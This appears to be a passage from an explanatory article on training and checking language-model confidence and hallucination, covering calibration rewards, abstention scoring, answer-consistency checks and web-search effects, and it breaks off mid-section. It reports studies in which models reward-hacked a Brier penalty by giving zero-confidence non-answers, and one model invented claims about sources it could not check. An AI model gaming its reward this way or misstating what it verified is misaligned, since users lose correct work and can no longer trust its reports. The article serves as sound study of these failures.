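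A model that declined every question would score zero. When the benchmark launched in November 2025, only three frontier models scored above zero. The others answered many questions correctly but lost at least as many points for wrong answers as they gained for correct ones.

The benchmark also publishes a "hallucination rate", which is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model didn't answer correctly, including those where it abstained. Grok 4 and GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting both answered 39% of the questions correctly, and their hallucination rates were 64% and 81%. Since these rates apply only to the remaining 61% of questions, Grok 4 was wrong on about 39% of all questions and GPT-5 on about 49%, which gives them index scores of roughly 0 and −10. About 56% of the answers GPT-5 gave were wrong.

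This rate covers only the questions a model doesn't answer correctly, so it can be high even for a model that rarely gives wrong answers. A model that answers 99 of 100 questions correctly and gets the last one wrong has a hallucination rate of 100%, while a model that gets 10 right, gets 45 wrong and abstains on 45 has a rate of 50%. A reader who wants to know how often an answer will be false needs the share of given answers that are wrong.

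*AA-Omniscience* finds that some models, including Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.1 405B, have little knowledge but low hallucination rates. It suggests these models may suit systems with access to outside tools, because a model that can detect gaps in its knowledge can pass those questions to a tool.

### Training with a reward for honest confidence

A single penalty reveals only whether a model's confidence is above or below one threshold. To get an actual probability, a trainer could apply the rule at every threshold at once. First multiply the payoffs by 1 − t, which changes no decision: a right answer earns 1 − t and a wrong one loses t. A model that states confidence p would answer under every threshold below p and abstain under every threshold above it. Averaging over all thresholds from 0 to 1 gives p − p²/2 for a right answer and −p²/2 for a wrong one. Doubling both gives

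right: 1 − (1 − p)²  wrong: −p²

In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) train language models with exactly this reward, but they arrive at it differently. They start with one point for a right answer and subtract the Brier penalty for the stated confidence. They call the method RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards.

If the true probability of being right is q, the average reward is

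q² − (p − q)²

As with the Brier score alone, the model does best by reporting p = q. Its average score is then q², which grows with q, so it also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. A model with a 60% chance of being right averages 0.36 if it reports 60% confidence and 0.20 if it claims certainty.

The reward must include a point for a right answer. When Damani and colleagues trained a model on the Brier penalty alone, it gave empty or trivial answers with zero confidence, so it was perfectly calibrated but never right.

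Replacing the Brier penalty with the logarithmic score, another proper scoring rule, can cause the same collapse. A guess with a 50% chance of being right, stated with 50% confidence, then scores 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence scores 0. Trying to answer scores better only when the chance of being right is above about 65%. Damani and colleagues tested this with a game in which a model sees up to five draws from five options and predicts the next. The model almost always chose an invalid option with zero confidence under the logarithmic reward, but predicted 34.4% of the draws correctly under the Brier reward, with an ECE of 0.02. On ordinary questions, though, the logarithmic version didn't collapse and did only slightly worse than the Brier version.

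The main experiment trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require facts from two documents. Each question came with eight paragraphs. The researchers removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so that the model would often lack the information it needed. They then tested it on questions with all the evidence present:

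| Model | Right | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| Reward for right answers only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 |

With the ordinary reward, the ECE was 37%, equal to the share of wrong answers, as happens when a model claims to be certain of everything. The AUROC of 0.50 means that its confidence didn't help to identify errors. RLCR corrected most of this overconfidence while getting almost as many answers right.

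The comparison somewhat favours RLCR, because the ordinary model was not trained to state its confidence. Prompting that model to analyse its uncertainty lowered its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34. The RLCR model had an ECE of 0.09 even without this analysis, so most of the improvement came from the reward. A stronger baseline, which uses a second language model trained to judge the first one's answers, reached an ECE of 0.07 but requires running two models.

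The training method samples 32 answers to each question and reinforces those whose reward is above the group's average. The usual version divides each reward's difference from the average by the group's standard deviation. Suppose two wrong answers to one question state confidences of 100% and 0%, for rewards of −1 and 0, and two wrong answers to another state 10% and 0%, for rewards of −0.01 and 0. After the division, both pairs count equally in training, although the first contains a much worse error. Damani and colleagues leave out the division, so the first pair counts a hundred times as much. They took this change from *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (Turtel and colleagues, 2025), which trains a model to forecast events and bases the reward on what happens.

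### When zero confidence makes errors free

Under the RLCR reward, an answer with zero confidence gets a reward of zero whether it is right or wrong. Reporting zero confidence therefore works like abstaining, and a model may learn to do it too often. Trying to answer correctly is always better in theory, but the advantage is tiny on hard questions. Raising the chance of being right from 10% to 20% adds 0.10 to the average reward in ordinary training but only 0.03 under RLCR.

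Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Dichotomy*, ran into this problem when they trained models that search for information. Their models could query a copy of Wikipedia from 2018 before answering. The researchers compared the full Brier term with a version that counts it at one third, and with a new "margin-separated" reward. These are the results for a model with 3 billion parameters on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries:

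| Reward | Right | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers only | 43.1% | 0.528 | 0.519 | 0.600 |
| Full Brier term | 22.3% | 0.091 | 0.091 | 0.941 |
| One third of the Brier term | 44.5% | 0.307 | 0.313 | 0.677 |
| Margin-separated | 45.5% | 0.303 | 0.303 | 0.699 |

The full Brier term produced by far the best calibration but about half as many right answers. Xuan and colleagues describe this as reward hacking, in which a model earns reward without doing the intended task.

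The ECE and Brier score in that row are equal, which may mean that the model learned to state only confidences of 0 or 1. Both scores would then equal the share of answers whose stated confidence didn't match whether they were right. If so, the model was sure of about 31% of its answers and right on about 71% of those, while nearly all its other answers were wrong. A user could filter out those other answers, so the model was more useful than its accuracy suggests. But the model with ordinary training got 43.1% right, so this one had also stopped finding many answers that it could have found.

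The full Brier term doesn't always reduce accuracy. Compared with ordinary training, it raised a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on Natural Questions from 61.1% to 65.2% but lowered it on HotpotQA from 54.8% to 48.7%. Damani and colleagues saw almost no loss on HotpotQA with their own 7-billion-parameter model. The risk seems to depend on the model and the difficulty of the questions.

The margin-separated reward makes sure that any right answer earns more than any wrong one:

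right: 1 + β₁ × (1 − (1 − p)²)  wrong: −β₂ × p²

A right answer earns at least 1 point, even with zero confidence, and a wrong answer earns at most 0. The weights β₁ and β₂ control how much the stated confidence matters.

But the reward encourages honesty only if the two weights are equal. For a true probability q, the average reward is highest where its slope with respect to p is zero:

β₁ × q × (1 − p) = β₂ × (1 − q) × p

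Solving for p gives the best confidence to state:

p = β₁q / (β₁q + β₂(1 − q))

For any q between 0 and 1, this equals q only when β₁ = β₂. For a model with a 50% chance of being right, the optimal stated confidence is 67% if β₁ is twice β₂ and 33% if β₂ is twice β₁. Unequal weights therefore train the model to be overconfident or underconfident. Xuan and colleagues don't state which weights they used.

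With equal weights β, the new reward is the same as a weighted Brier reward. It equals 1 + β times the following expression, where y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

y − (β / (1 + β)) × (p − y)²

Setting β to one half gives 1.5 times the reward that uses one third of the Brier term. That reward also keeps a gap between right and wrong answers, since a right answer always earns at least two thirds of a point. The two did about equally well on Natural Questions with the 3-billion-parameter model, but the margin-separated reward had a lower ECE on HotpotQA (0.286 compared with 0.329). This difference could come from the strength of the Brier term, from unequal weights or from chance. The experiments do support making the Brier term count for less than a right answer.

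An expected calibration error of about 0.30 is still high. In a pilot comparison, Xuan and colleagues found that web search made models more confident in their wrong answers. Their best reward removed less than half of the resulting calibration error on Natural Questions.

### Rewards that depend on the question

Models trained with these rewards always answer, even if they state zero confidence. In *CalibraRL*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) instead let the model say "I don't know" and adjust the reward for doing so to each question. They give the model five Wikipedia passages with every question and sample 32 responses during training.

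A right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 1, with half of the Brier penalty subtracted from either score. The confidence used in this penalty is the average probability of the answer's tokens, so the model doesn't state its confidence. The reward for abstaining depends on the model's other attempts at the same question. If most were wrong, abstaining earns up to half a point, and if most were right, it loses up to half a point.

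Suppose 16 of the 32 responses abstain, 4 are right and 12 are wrong. The method first treats every accuracy from 0% to 100% as equally likely. Updating on the 16 answers gives a 97.5% probability that the model's accuracy on this question is below one half. The reward for abstaining is 0.5 × (2 × 0.975 − 1), or about 0.48. With one wrong answer and no right ones, the probability would be only 75% and the reward 0.25, because one answer is weaker evidence than 16.

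Zhang and colleagues report that CalibraRL has the highest accuracy among answered questions in all six combinations of model and dataset. How much this is worth depends on the cost of an error. The table gives results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on Natural Questions, as shares of all questions. Its scores, in points per 100 questions, apply penalties of 1 and 3 points, and all its figures are calculated from the reported measures:

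| Training reward | Right | Wrong | No answer | Score, errors cost 1 | Score, errors cost 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers only | 49.5% | 50.5% | 0.1% | −1.0 | −101.9 |
| Fixed: +1, −1, 0 for abstaining | 33.7% | 19.4% | 46.9% | 14.3 | −24.5 |
| CalibraRL | 26.5% | 12.1% | 61.4% | 14.4 | −9.8 |

CalibraRL gave about a quarter as many wrong answers as ordinary training, but only about half as many right ones. If a wrong answer loses one point, CalibraRL did no better here than the simpler fixed reward. On TriviaQA, which has easier questions, even ordinary training beat it by this measure with both of the models tested. CalibraRL has a clear advantage when a wrong answer loses 3 points, but 31% of its answers were wrong, so its score is still negative and lower than that of a model that never answers.

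Training also improved calibration, lowering the ECE of the Llama model's answers on Natural Questions from 0.318 to 0.193. The ECE covers only answered questions, and accuracy on those rose from 43% to 69%. If the model was overconfident both before and after training, its average confidence also rose, from about 75% to about 88%. Its confidence fits its answers better because it now declines most of the questions it would get wrong.

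The Brier penalty contributed little to the result. Without it, accuracy among the Llama model's answers, averaged over three datasets, fell from 68.7% to 67.3%. For a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, it fell from 65.2% to 64.5%. Zhang and colleagues used one random seed for all runs, so differences this small could be due to chance.

### Whether the learned confidence carries over

A model could learn how often it is right on its training questions without learning to recognise a doubtful answer elsewhere. Xuan and colleagues tested their models on SimpleQA Verified, a set of 1,000 hard factual questions not used in training. With the margin-separated reward, the ECE of the 3-billion-parameter model was 0.192, compared with 0.610 after ordinary training. The AUROC improved less, from 0.702 to 0.763. The questions were still short and factual, and the model could look up answers in the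 same copy of Wikipedia as in training, so the test didn't require much transfer.

Zhang and colleagues found mixed results when they trained on one dataset and tested on another. With one point deducted for each error, a Llama model trained on TriviaQA scored 9.7 on Natural Questions, compared with 14.4 for the model trained on Natural Questions. On HotpotQA it scored −1.4, compared with 5.1 for the model trained there. The model trained on TriviaQA's easier questions was not cautious enough on the harder datasets.

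The widest test comes from Damani and colleagues, who took the model trained on HotpotQA and gave it six other kinds of question. They range from obscure facts in SimpleQA to school mathematics in GSM8K:

| Test | RLCR, right | Ordinary training, ECE | RLCR, ECE | RLCR, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 12.1% | 0.88 | 0.34 | 0.60 |
| TriviaQA | 60.8% | 0.38 | 0.06 | 0.73 |
| CommonsenseQA | 91.3% | 0.09 | 0.30 | 0.73 |
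| GPQA | 41.5% | 0.60 | 0.16 | 0.55 |
| MATH-500 | 45.4% | 0.61 | 0.19 | 0.72 |
| GSM8K | 86.3% | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.74 |

On average, RLCR lowered the ECE from 0.46 to 0.21. CommonsenseQA is the exception, and Damani and colleagues explain that the ordinary model looks well calibrated there by coincidence. It is nearly always 85% to 100% confident, and it answers 91% of this test correctly.

The RLCR model's confidence instead stays too close to the middle. It was right 12% of the time on SimpleQA, and if it was overconfident throughout, its average confidence was about 46%. On CommonsenseQA it was right 91% of the time, and if it was underconfident throughout, its average confidence was about 61%. Its confidence only partly reflected that SimpleQA was much harder for it.

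A fixed confidence of 60% for every answer would do almost as well as RLCR on average ECE, at 0.23. Much of the improvement over ordinary training could therefore come from the model no longer assigning full confidence to its answers. But a fixed confidence would have an AUROC of 0.5 on every test, while RLCR averages 0.68. RLCR's average Brier score is also better, at 0.21 compared with about 0.25. So the model carried over some ability to distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones, though very little on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions.

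How well the training carries over to other subjects also depends on the training questions. When Damani and colleagues trained the same model on mathematics instead, its ECE on SimpleQA was 0.54. Another version, first trained on 500 worked examples of uncertainty analysis, began to put seemingly random numbers in its answers to questions unrelated to mathematics. Its accuracy on other subjects dropped to 43.8%, and adding a warning to the prompt raised it to 49.8%.

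One SimpleQA question asked who won the Oceanography Society's Jerlov Award in 2018. The right answer is Annick Bricaud. The model with ordinary training answered "Laurence C. Smith" with 100% confidence, while the RLCR model answered "Dr. David W. Schiedek" with 25% confidence. The RLCR model's lower confidence was a useful warning, but its reasons were partly invented. It wrote that the winner wasn't named on the society's website or in other reliable sources, which it had no way to check.

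## Search hit counts and repeated answers

People who use a commercial model can't change its training, but they can check how many search hits a topic gets, since a model has probably read little about an obscure one. They can also ask the same question several times and see whether the answers agree. Only the hit count is an external signal, because the repeated answers come from the model itself. An engineer who writes as Jadair tried both checks in *A Black-Box Procedure for LLM Confidence in Critical Applications*, a 2026 LessWrong post. Jadair put 640 questions about eight sports leagues to four models, and presents the results as exploratory, a source of hypotheses that still need testing.

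### What models learn about rare subjects

There is good evidence that models know less about rare facts. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) searched the training text of several open models for documents relevant to quiz questions. For a question about the city where Dante was born, they counted the documents that mention both Dante and Florence. The largest BLOOM model, with 176 billion parameters, got 25% of questions right when there were about ten relevant documents and more than 55% when there were about ten thousand. The counts are rough, because when the researchers read 300 of the counted documents, only a third contained enough information to answer the question.

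Two checks suggest that models do worse on rare facts because they have seen fewer relevant documents, not because the questions are harder. People who could read the relevant text did best on the rarest facts. Kandpal and colleagues also trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters twice, the second time without any of the documents relevant to a sample of questions. Its accuracy fell sharply on questions for which many documents had been removed, so those documents were probably why it had answered correctly before.

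Developers of commercial models rarely publish their training text, so outsiders have to count documents elsewhere. This can work because large text collections resemble each other. Across five public collections, counts of relevant documents had rank correlations of 0.87 to 0.97.

A count of pages about a subject is less informative than a count of pages that contain the fact. Kandpal and colleagues also counted documents that mention only the subject of the question. Accuracy rose with this count overall, but the correlation disappeared among questions whose subject and answer appeared together in fewer than five documents. A hit count for a league's name has the same weakness, which matters most for rare facts, where users most need a warning.

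Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022), in *When Not to Trust Language Models*, used monthly Wikipedia page views to measure a subject's popularity. They created PopQA, a set of about 14,000 questions on subjects from famous to obscure, which Zong and colleagues later used to test their prompts. The correlation between popularity (on a logarithmic scale) and a right answer was about 0.4 for the best GPT-3 model and about 0.1 for a small open model. Even for GPT-3, then, popularity accounted for only about 16% (0.4 squared) of the variation in whether an answer was right. On the 4,000 least popular questions, models of very different sizes all got between 15% and 19% right.

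A subject's popularity was more useful for deciding when to look something up. Retrieved Wikipedia text helped with obscure subjects but sometimes led large models to wrong answers about popular ones. Mallen and colleagues therefore retrieved text only when a subject's popularity was below a threshold, which improved results on PopQA by up to 10% and halved the cost of using GPT-3.

Kirchenbauer, Honke and colleagues (*LMD3*, 2024) measured how densely a model's training text covers a question, counting texts with similar meanings as well as exact copies. They added copies and paraphrases of 1,000 exam questions to a model's later training data. Density rose around those questions, and higher density predicted higher accuracy.

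The evidence from ordinary training text was much weaker. For this text, the researchers measured perplexity, which is lower when a model assigns a text a higher probability. Perplexity fell slightly as density rose when they measured density from the most similar training texts, but it rose with density when they used a random sample. Jadair cites *LMD3* as showing that density predicts accuracy, but the paper showed this only for questions deliberately added to the training data.

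### Eight leagues and 50 million hits

Jadair searched Google for each league's name followed by "2023" and used the number of results to estimate how much text about that league was in the models' training data. The leagues ranged from the National Football League (NFL) to the Finnish Women's Basketball League. The main question was how many hours of play a league had in total in the season ending in 2023, including playoffs but not overtime. No website readily gives this figure, so a model has to find the number of games and multiply it by their length. Jadair worked out the right answers by hand.

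Gemini 3 Flash, Opus 4.6, ChatGPT-5-mini and Grok 4.2 Fast each answered the question ten times per league, in two runs of five. Each answer came from a new conversation with web search on. Jadair turned off the models' memory of earlier conversations because it had made their answers artificially consistent. Accuracy here means closeness to the right number, so an answer that is 30% too high has an accuracy of 70%.

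For Gemini 3 Flash, the only model in the hit-count comparison, accuracy dropped sharply for leagues with fewer than about 50 million hits. The three leagues with the fewest hits also had the lowest accuracy. If hits and accuracy were unrelated, the chance of this would be 1 in 56. But a lack of training text may not be the reason, because the model could search the web, where game counts for an obscure league are also harder to find.

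The 50 million threshold comes from one model and eight leagues, and Jadair expects it to vary with the model and topic. The hit counts are also doubtful. Google's totals are rough estimates, and many of the pages probably match only some of the words, since tens of millions of pages can hardly be about one season of a minor league.

The models' stated confidence was even less useful. Jadair found that, across 64 groups of five answers, a straight-line relationship with stated confidence accounted for only 2% of the variation in accuracy (R² = 0.02). In one case, Gemini gave a confidence of 90% for an answer that was almost 30% off.

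This comparison doesn't measure calibration. The prompt asked for the model's confidence in its answer, which normally means the probability that the answer is right, while Jadair measured how close the answer was. Also, 93% of the answers were within 10% of the right number, and such a narrow range of accuracy tends to lower R².

### From hit counts to a two-step procedure

Repeated answers gave a much stronger result. Jadair defined the stability of five answers as one minus their standard deviation divided by their mean, so five identical answers have a stability of 100%. Across the 64 groups, stability and average accuracy had an R² of 0.94.

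The five groups furthest from the trend all came from the Finnish basketball league and the Swedish Hockey League. In four of them, the answers were more consistent than their accuracy would predict. ChatGPT-5-mini, for example, repeatedly guessed too many games for the Finnish league.

To find such cases, Jadair asked a simpler question with web search off: how many points or goals did the winning team score in the league's final game? Each model answered it for five different years. Removing the groups where a model had declined to answer left 52 groups and raised R² to 0.995. This led to a two-step procedure:

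1. Turn web search off and ask a few simple questions about the topic that are easy to check. If the model declines to answer, don't use it for this topic.
2. Turn web search on, ask the real question five times in separate conversations, and compare the answers. The more they agree, the more they can be trusted.

The first version of the procedure began with a search hit count. Jadair removed it after feedback that it added little to the simple questions. The questions test what a model has learned, while a hit count only suggests what its training data might have included.

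The filter in the first step works only if a model declines to answer when it doesn't know. Gemini 3 Flash answered for every league and every year covered by its training, including leagues it consistently got wrong, so the filter removed none of its groups. For the league with the fewest hits, five of the eight runs gave no answers, and the other three gave only wrong ones. Jadair kept groups with wrong answers in the analysis, so a user who also rejects models for wrong answers applies a stricter test than the one used to get the R² of 0.995.

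Jadair developed the procedure on half of the data and tested it on the other half. The trend from the first half predicted average accuracy in the second to within 3.6 percentage points, with an average error of about 0.3. But the test used the same leagues and question, and half of its groups came from models used to develop the procedure. All 320 answers to the main question concern just eight correct numbers.

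### Why the line is so straight

A test on new leagues could also produce a nearly straight line, because stability and accuracy both come from the same five answers. Suppose four answers are right and the fifth is too high by a fraction d. Their average accuracy is 1 − d/5. The standard deviation is d/√5 times the right answer, or about 0.45d times it, and for small errors the mean is close to the right answer. This gives

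accuracy = 1 − 0.2d  stability ≈ 1 − 0.45d

Accuracy therefore falls by a little less than half as much as stability, whatever the model or topic. The following invented examples all have a right answer of 100 hours:

| Five answers | Average accuracy | Stability | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100, 100, 100, 100, 100 | 100% | 100% | 100 |
| 100, 100, 100, 100, 110 | 98% | 96% | 100 |
| 100, 100, 100, 100, 130 | 94% | 87% | 100 |
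| 100, 100, 100, 100, 150 | 90% | 80% | 100 |
| 100, 100, 100, 130, 130 | 88% | 85% | 100 |
| 130, 130, 130, 130, 130 | 70% | 100% | 130 |

A straight line fitted to the first four rows has an R² of 0.999, slightly higher than Jadair found. The last two rows deviate from the line because the same error occurs more than once.

The real data probably contain many groups like those in the first four rows. Only about 22 of the 320 answers, which came from 64 groups of five, were off by more than 10%. For the NFL, ChatGPT-5-mini and Grok 4.2 Fast each had a group in which one of the five answers gave total game time, including breaks, instead of playing time. The high R² suggests that large errors seldom repeated in the groups that remained after filtering, but it doesn't show that stability can detect the errors that do repeat.

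A user also needs one answer, not the average accuracy of five answers. In the table, the median is right in the first five rows, even where stability is low, and wrong only in the last row, where stability is perfect.

### Agreement between written answers

Most answers aren't numbers, and Jadair suggests using semantic entropy for those. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, sampled ten answers to each question and grouped them by meaning. Two answers belong to the same group if each implies the other. If p_k is the share of answers in group k, the entropy is

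SE = −Σ p_k × log p_k

Ten answers with the same meaning have an entropy of 0. If seven answers are Paris, two are Rome and one is Berlin, the entropy is 0.80. If all ten have different meanings, it is 2.30. This simple version needs only the text of the answers. The main version also uses token probabilities, and the two performed about equally well.

Semantic entropy predicted wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.790 across 30 combinations of models and tasks. Entropy based on the exact wording reached 0.691, and asking the model whether its answer was true reached 0.698. The tasks included trivia, biology and mathematics, so this evidence is much broader than the evidence from eight sports leagues. But it comes only from open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, which are now old.

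Grouping answers also requires judgement. When a model gave a television service's launch date sometimes as 1998 and sometimes as 1 October 1998, the method treated the answers as conflicting and raised a false alarm.

Farquhar and colleagues designed the method to catch what they call confabulations, wrong answers that change for no good reason. They acknowledge that it doesn't help when a model consistently repeats a falsehood it has learned. The simpler agreement check by Kalai and colleagues probably missed many wrong answers for the same reason.

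### Errors that repeat

Later studies measured how often repeated errors escape detection. In *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026), an open Llama model with 8 billion parameters gave ten identical answers for about 12% of its hallucinations on SQuAD, a reading-comprehension test. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) found that repeated errors are as common or more common in larger models, and that four detection methods, not all based on agreement, had clear difficulty catching them.

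Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026), in *From Tokens to Semantics*, tested semantic entropy on newer commercial models. Depending on the dataset, all the sampled answers fell into one group for 39% to 99% of the questions on which a model hallucinated, so the entropy was zero. The table shows AUROC values for GPT-5.4. The second score measures how similar the answers are without sorting them into groups, and the third measures how much the model's average token probability varies between answers:

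| Dataset | Semantic entropy | Graded similarity | Token probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance and law facts | 0.507 | 0.538 | 0.721 |
| AmbigQA (ambiguous questions) | 0.623 | 0.629 | 0.630 |
| Financial summaries | 0.492 | 0.750 | 0.560 |
| HotpotQA | 0.624 | 0.668 | 0.709 |
| SQuAD | 0.481 | 0.549 | 0.745 |
| Questions on long documents | 0.620 | 0.620 | 0.685 |
| Handwritten cheques | 0.500 | 0.774 | 0.812 |

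Semantic entropy was close to chance on four of the seven datasets, probably in part because of how Pawar and colleagues grouped the answers. They grouped answers whose similarity, measured numerically, was above a threshold, instead of checking whether the answers imply each other, as Farquhar and colleagues did. Two cheque amounts that differ by one digit can pass this threshold. The graded score uses the same similarity measure and reached 0.774 on cheques, so the answers must have differed in ways that the grouping hid. For numbers, Jadair's stability measure would avoid this problem.

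The datasets are also small, with 30 to 200 questions each, and no method was clearly best on any of them. Token probabilities have limits too. Some commercial services don't provide them, and a model can repeat an error and assign it a high probability every time.

Making the answers more varied doesn't reliably help. Pawar and colleagues raised the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words, from 0.5 to 1.2. The average AUROC of methods combining both kinds of signal rose from 0.634 to 0.706 on HotpotQA but fell from 0.700 to 0.461 on AmbigQA. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning* instead trains the model to vary its answers more when it is uncertain, but an ordinary user of a commercial model can't do this training.

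Rewording the question is easier. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) distinguishes errors that a model corrects when the question is reworded from errors that recur whatever the wording. It calls the recurring errors "confabulation", nearly the opposite of what Farquhar and colleagues mean by the word. Jadair repeated the question with the same wording each time, so some of the consistent errors might have changed with different wording.

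Generating ten answers also takes about ten times as much computation as generating one. Zollo and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Calibration for Reasoning LLMs from a Single Generation*, sample repeated answers in advance and use their agreement to train a small predictor, which then estimates confidence from a single answer. But a predictor trained on agreement may also give high confidence to errors that the model repeats consistently.

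Comparing different models could expose some of these errors. *Too Consistent to Detect* reports better detection with a method that draws on a second model. MIT News described work by Kimia Hamidieh and colleagues that also looks beyond one model's agreement with itself. But a second model helps only if it doesn't make the same mistake. The text collections that Kandpal and colleagues compared covered much the same facts, so models trained on them may have similar gaps.

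## Web search: more right answers, more confidence in the wrong ones

A search engine can supply facts that a model never learned, so it can correct a mistake that the model would otherwise repeat every time. In Chhikara's test, GPT-4o got about 35% of SimpleQA's hard factual questions right without search. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) reports that a version of GPT-4o with web search gets 90% right. But search may also leave a model more confident in the answers it still gets wrong.

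### One small model, two kinds of tool

Xuan and colleagues ran a pilot experiment with Qwen2.5-3B, an open model with 3 billion parameters, before they trained models with the rewards described earlier. The model answered questions from memory, with a search tool and instructions for using it, and with the same kind of tool after reinforcement learning had taught it to search. They repeated the comparison on mathematics problems with a code interpreter, which runs programs the model writes. Two of the mathematics tests come from AIME, a difficult American school competition.

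They wanted to know how a tool changes the model's confidence when it is wrong. To keep the comparison fair, they averaged its stated confidence only over questions that it got wrong in all three settings:

| Tool and test | Right: memory | Right: tool | Right: tool and training | Confidence when wrong: memory | Tool | Tool and training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search, Natural Questions | 15.5% | 34.3% | 43.1% | 87.9% | 90.1% | 94.8% |
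| Search, HotpotQA | 18.7% | 22.4% | 27.4% | 85.9% | 91.1% | 96.7% |
| Code, AIME 2024 | 12.2% | 4.4% | 18.2% | 96.8% | 91.5% | 86.8% |
| Code, AIME 2025 | 15.7% | 5.8% | 19.8% | 96.8% | 90.4% | 87.9% |
| Code, MATH-500 | 63.4% | 48.6% | 77.0% | 97.1% | 91.3% | 89.0% |

Trained search nearly tripled the share of right answers on Natural Questions, but confidence in the persistent errors rose by about 7 percentage points. On HotpotQA, that confidence rose by about 11 points. With code, it fell by 8 to 10 points. Xuan and colleagues report that both the increases and the decreases from memory to trained tool use were statistically significant.

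Search alone accounts for less than half of the rise in confidence in wrong answers. Without training, the search tool raised it by 2.2 points on Natural Questions and 5.2 on HotpotQA, and training added another 4.7 and 5.6. The training rewarded right answers and the correct format, but not calibrated confidence. Damani and colleagues trained a model without a search tool, rewarding only right answers, and it expressed certainty almost every time. Training Qwen the same way as before but without search would show how much of the rise comes from the training itself.

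The contrast with code is also hard to attribute to the tool, because the tests differed in other ways. Search was tested on factual questions and code on math problems, the model started out about 10 points more confident on the math, and the two training methods differed. Without training, the code interpreter made the model much less accurate, so the model's confidence may have fallen because its programs kept failing.

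Xuan and colleagues cite BrowseComp and BrowseComp-ZH, English and Chinese tests of persistent web browsing, as evidence that models with search tools have higher calibration errors than models without them. They present their pilot as a test of whether all tools have this effect.

### Why a search might raise confidence

Xuan and colleagues attribute the difference to the feedback each tool gives. A faulty program often stops with an error message, which is evidence that something went wrong. A search usually returns results whether or not they answer the question. The retrieved text often shares words with the question, and the model may mistake this overlap for support. It may also treat searching as checking the answer, and become more confident for that reason alone.

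Two errors by commercial models, described in *Look It Up* (Kale, 2026), show how a search can go wrong without any obvious sign. Asked who was chief executive of the Open Knowledge Foundation as of 2016, a model searched for "OKF CEO", leaving out the year, and answered Renata Avila instead of Pavel Richter. Asked who was president of Mozambique in 1996, a model searched for the right thing but answered Samora Machel, citing a newspaper article from 1975. The president in 1996 was Joaquim Chissano. Both answers named someone who had held the job at another time. Kale doesn't give the model's confidence in either answer.

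The explanation is plausible, but the pilot didn't test it. That would require changing the passages while keeping the questions and the model the same. Liu and colleagues came closer to such a test when they found that even irrelevant passages can raise stated confidence. Their finding supports the idea that a model reacts to the presence of retrieved text as well as its content.

Error messages also catch only some mistakes, since a program can run without errors and still compute the wrong thing. Even after training, the model with the code interpreter had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.69 on each AIME set, about the same as the trained search model's 0.70 on HotpotQA. On the easier MATH-500 problems, the code model's ECE was 0.15. Much of the difference in ECE therefore comes from how many questions the model gets wrong, whichever tool it uses.

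### Fewer errors, with less warning

Search can make a model more confident in its wrong answers without worsening its overall calibration. If search raises accuracy by more than it raises average confidence, the gap between the two shrinks.

Training with search probably narrowed the gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy on Natural Questions. The pilot doesn't report an ECE for the model answering from memory, but if the model's average confidence over all questions was about 88%, as it was on the persistent errors, its confidence exceeded its accuracy by roughly 72 percentage points. After training with search, the ECE was 0.528, or about 53 points. The gap would have failed to narrow only if the model's average confidence from memory was about 68% or less, which is unlikely given its 88% confidence in the persistent errors.

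The same estimate for HotpotQA gives a gap of about 67 points from memory and 70 with trained search. Search raised accuracy by only about 9 points there, less than it raised confidence. So the same tool, model and training probably improved overall calibration on the other set of questions but left it about the same or slightly worse on HotpotQA.

Which measure matters depends on what a user does with the answers. On Natural Questions, a user who accepts every answer would get about 57 wrong per 100 with trained search, compared with about 85 from memory. The remaining errors would be a little harder to spot for a user who decides which answers to check by their stated confidence, although confidence in wrong answers was already 88% without search, too high to give much warning.

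The quality of the search makes a large difference. The pilot apparently used the same 2018 copy of Wikipedia as the later training. Xuan and colleagues also gave the trained models live Google results through a commercial service, using the questions of SimpleQA Verified. These are the results for models trained with the ordinary reward. The last column is the share of wrong answers, which is also the highest ECE that overconfidence alone could produce:

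| Model | Right, 2018 Wikipedia | ECE, 2018 Wikipedia | Right, live search | Highest ECE from overconfidence, live search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 34.8% | 0.610 | 76.2% | 0.238 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 40.7% | 0.441 | 70.3% | 0.297 |
| Qwen3-4B | 42.2% | 0.287 | 85.3% | 0.147 |

A model that gave every answer with full confidence would be better calibrated with live search than with the old encyclopedia, because more of its answers would be right. Better search can therefore reduce calibration error without making the model any more careful. Fan and colleagues report that GPT-5 in its thinking mode, which reasons before answering, reaches 95.1% accuracy on SimpleQA with web search. At that accuracy, overconfidence could produce an ECE of at most 0.049, so a low ECE would be little evidence that the model can recognise the answers it still gets wrong.

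### Four commercial models on dated facts

The Qwen models are small, and larger commercial models may behave differently. In August 2026, Kale tested two models from OpenAI and two from Anthropic, each with its developer's search tool. The main set contains 783 questions about facts tied to a date, such as who held an office in a given year. All the facts predate the models' training cutoffs, so a model could in principle answer from memory.

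Each model answered every question with search off and with search available, and gave a confidence between 0 and 1. It could search at most twice and decided for itself whether to search. Kale counted an answer as right if it matched the reference answer or an accepted variant:

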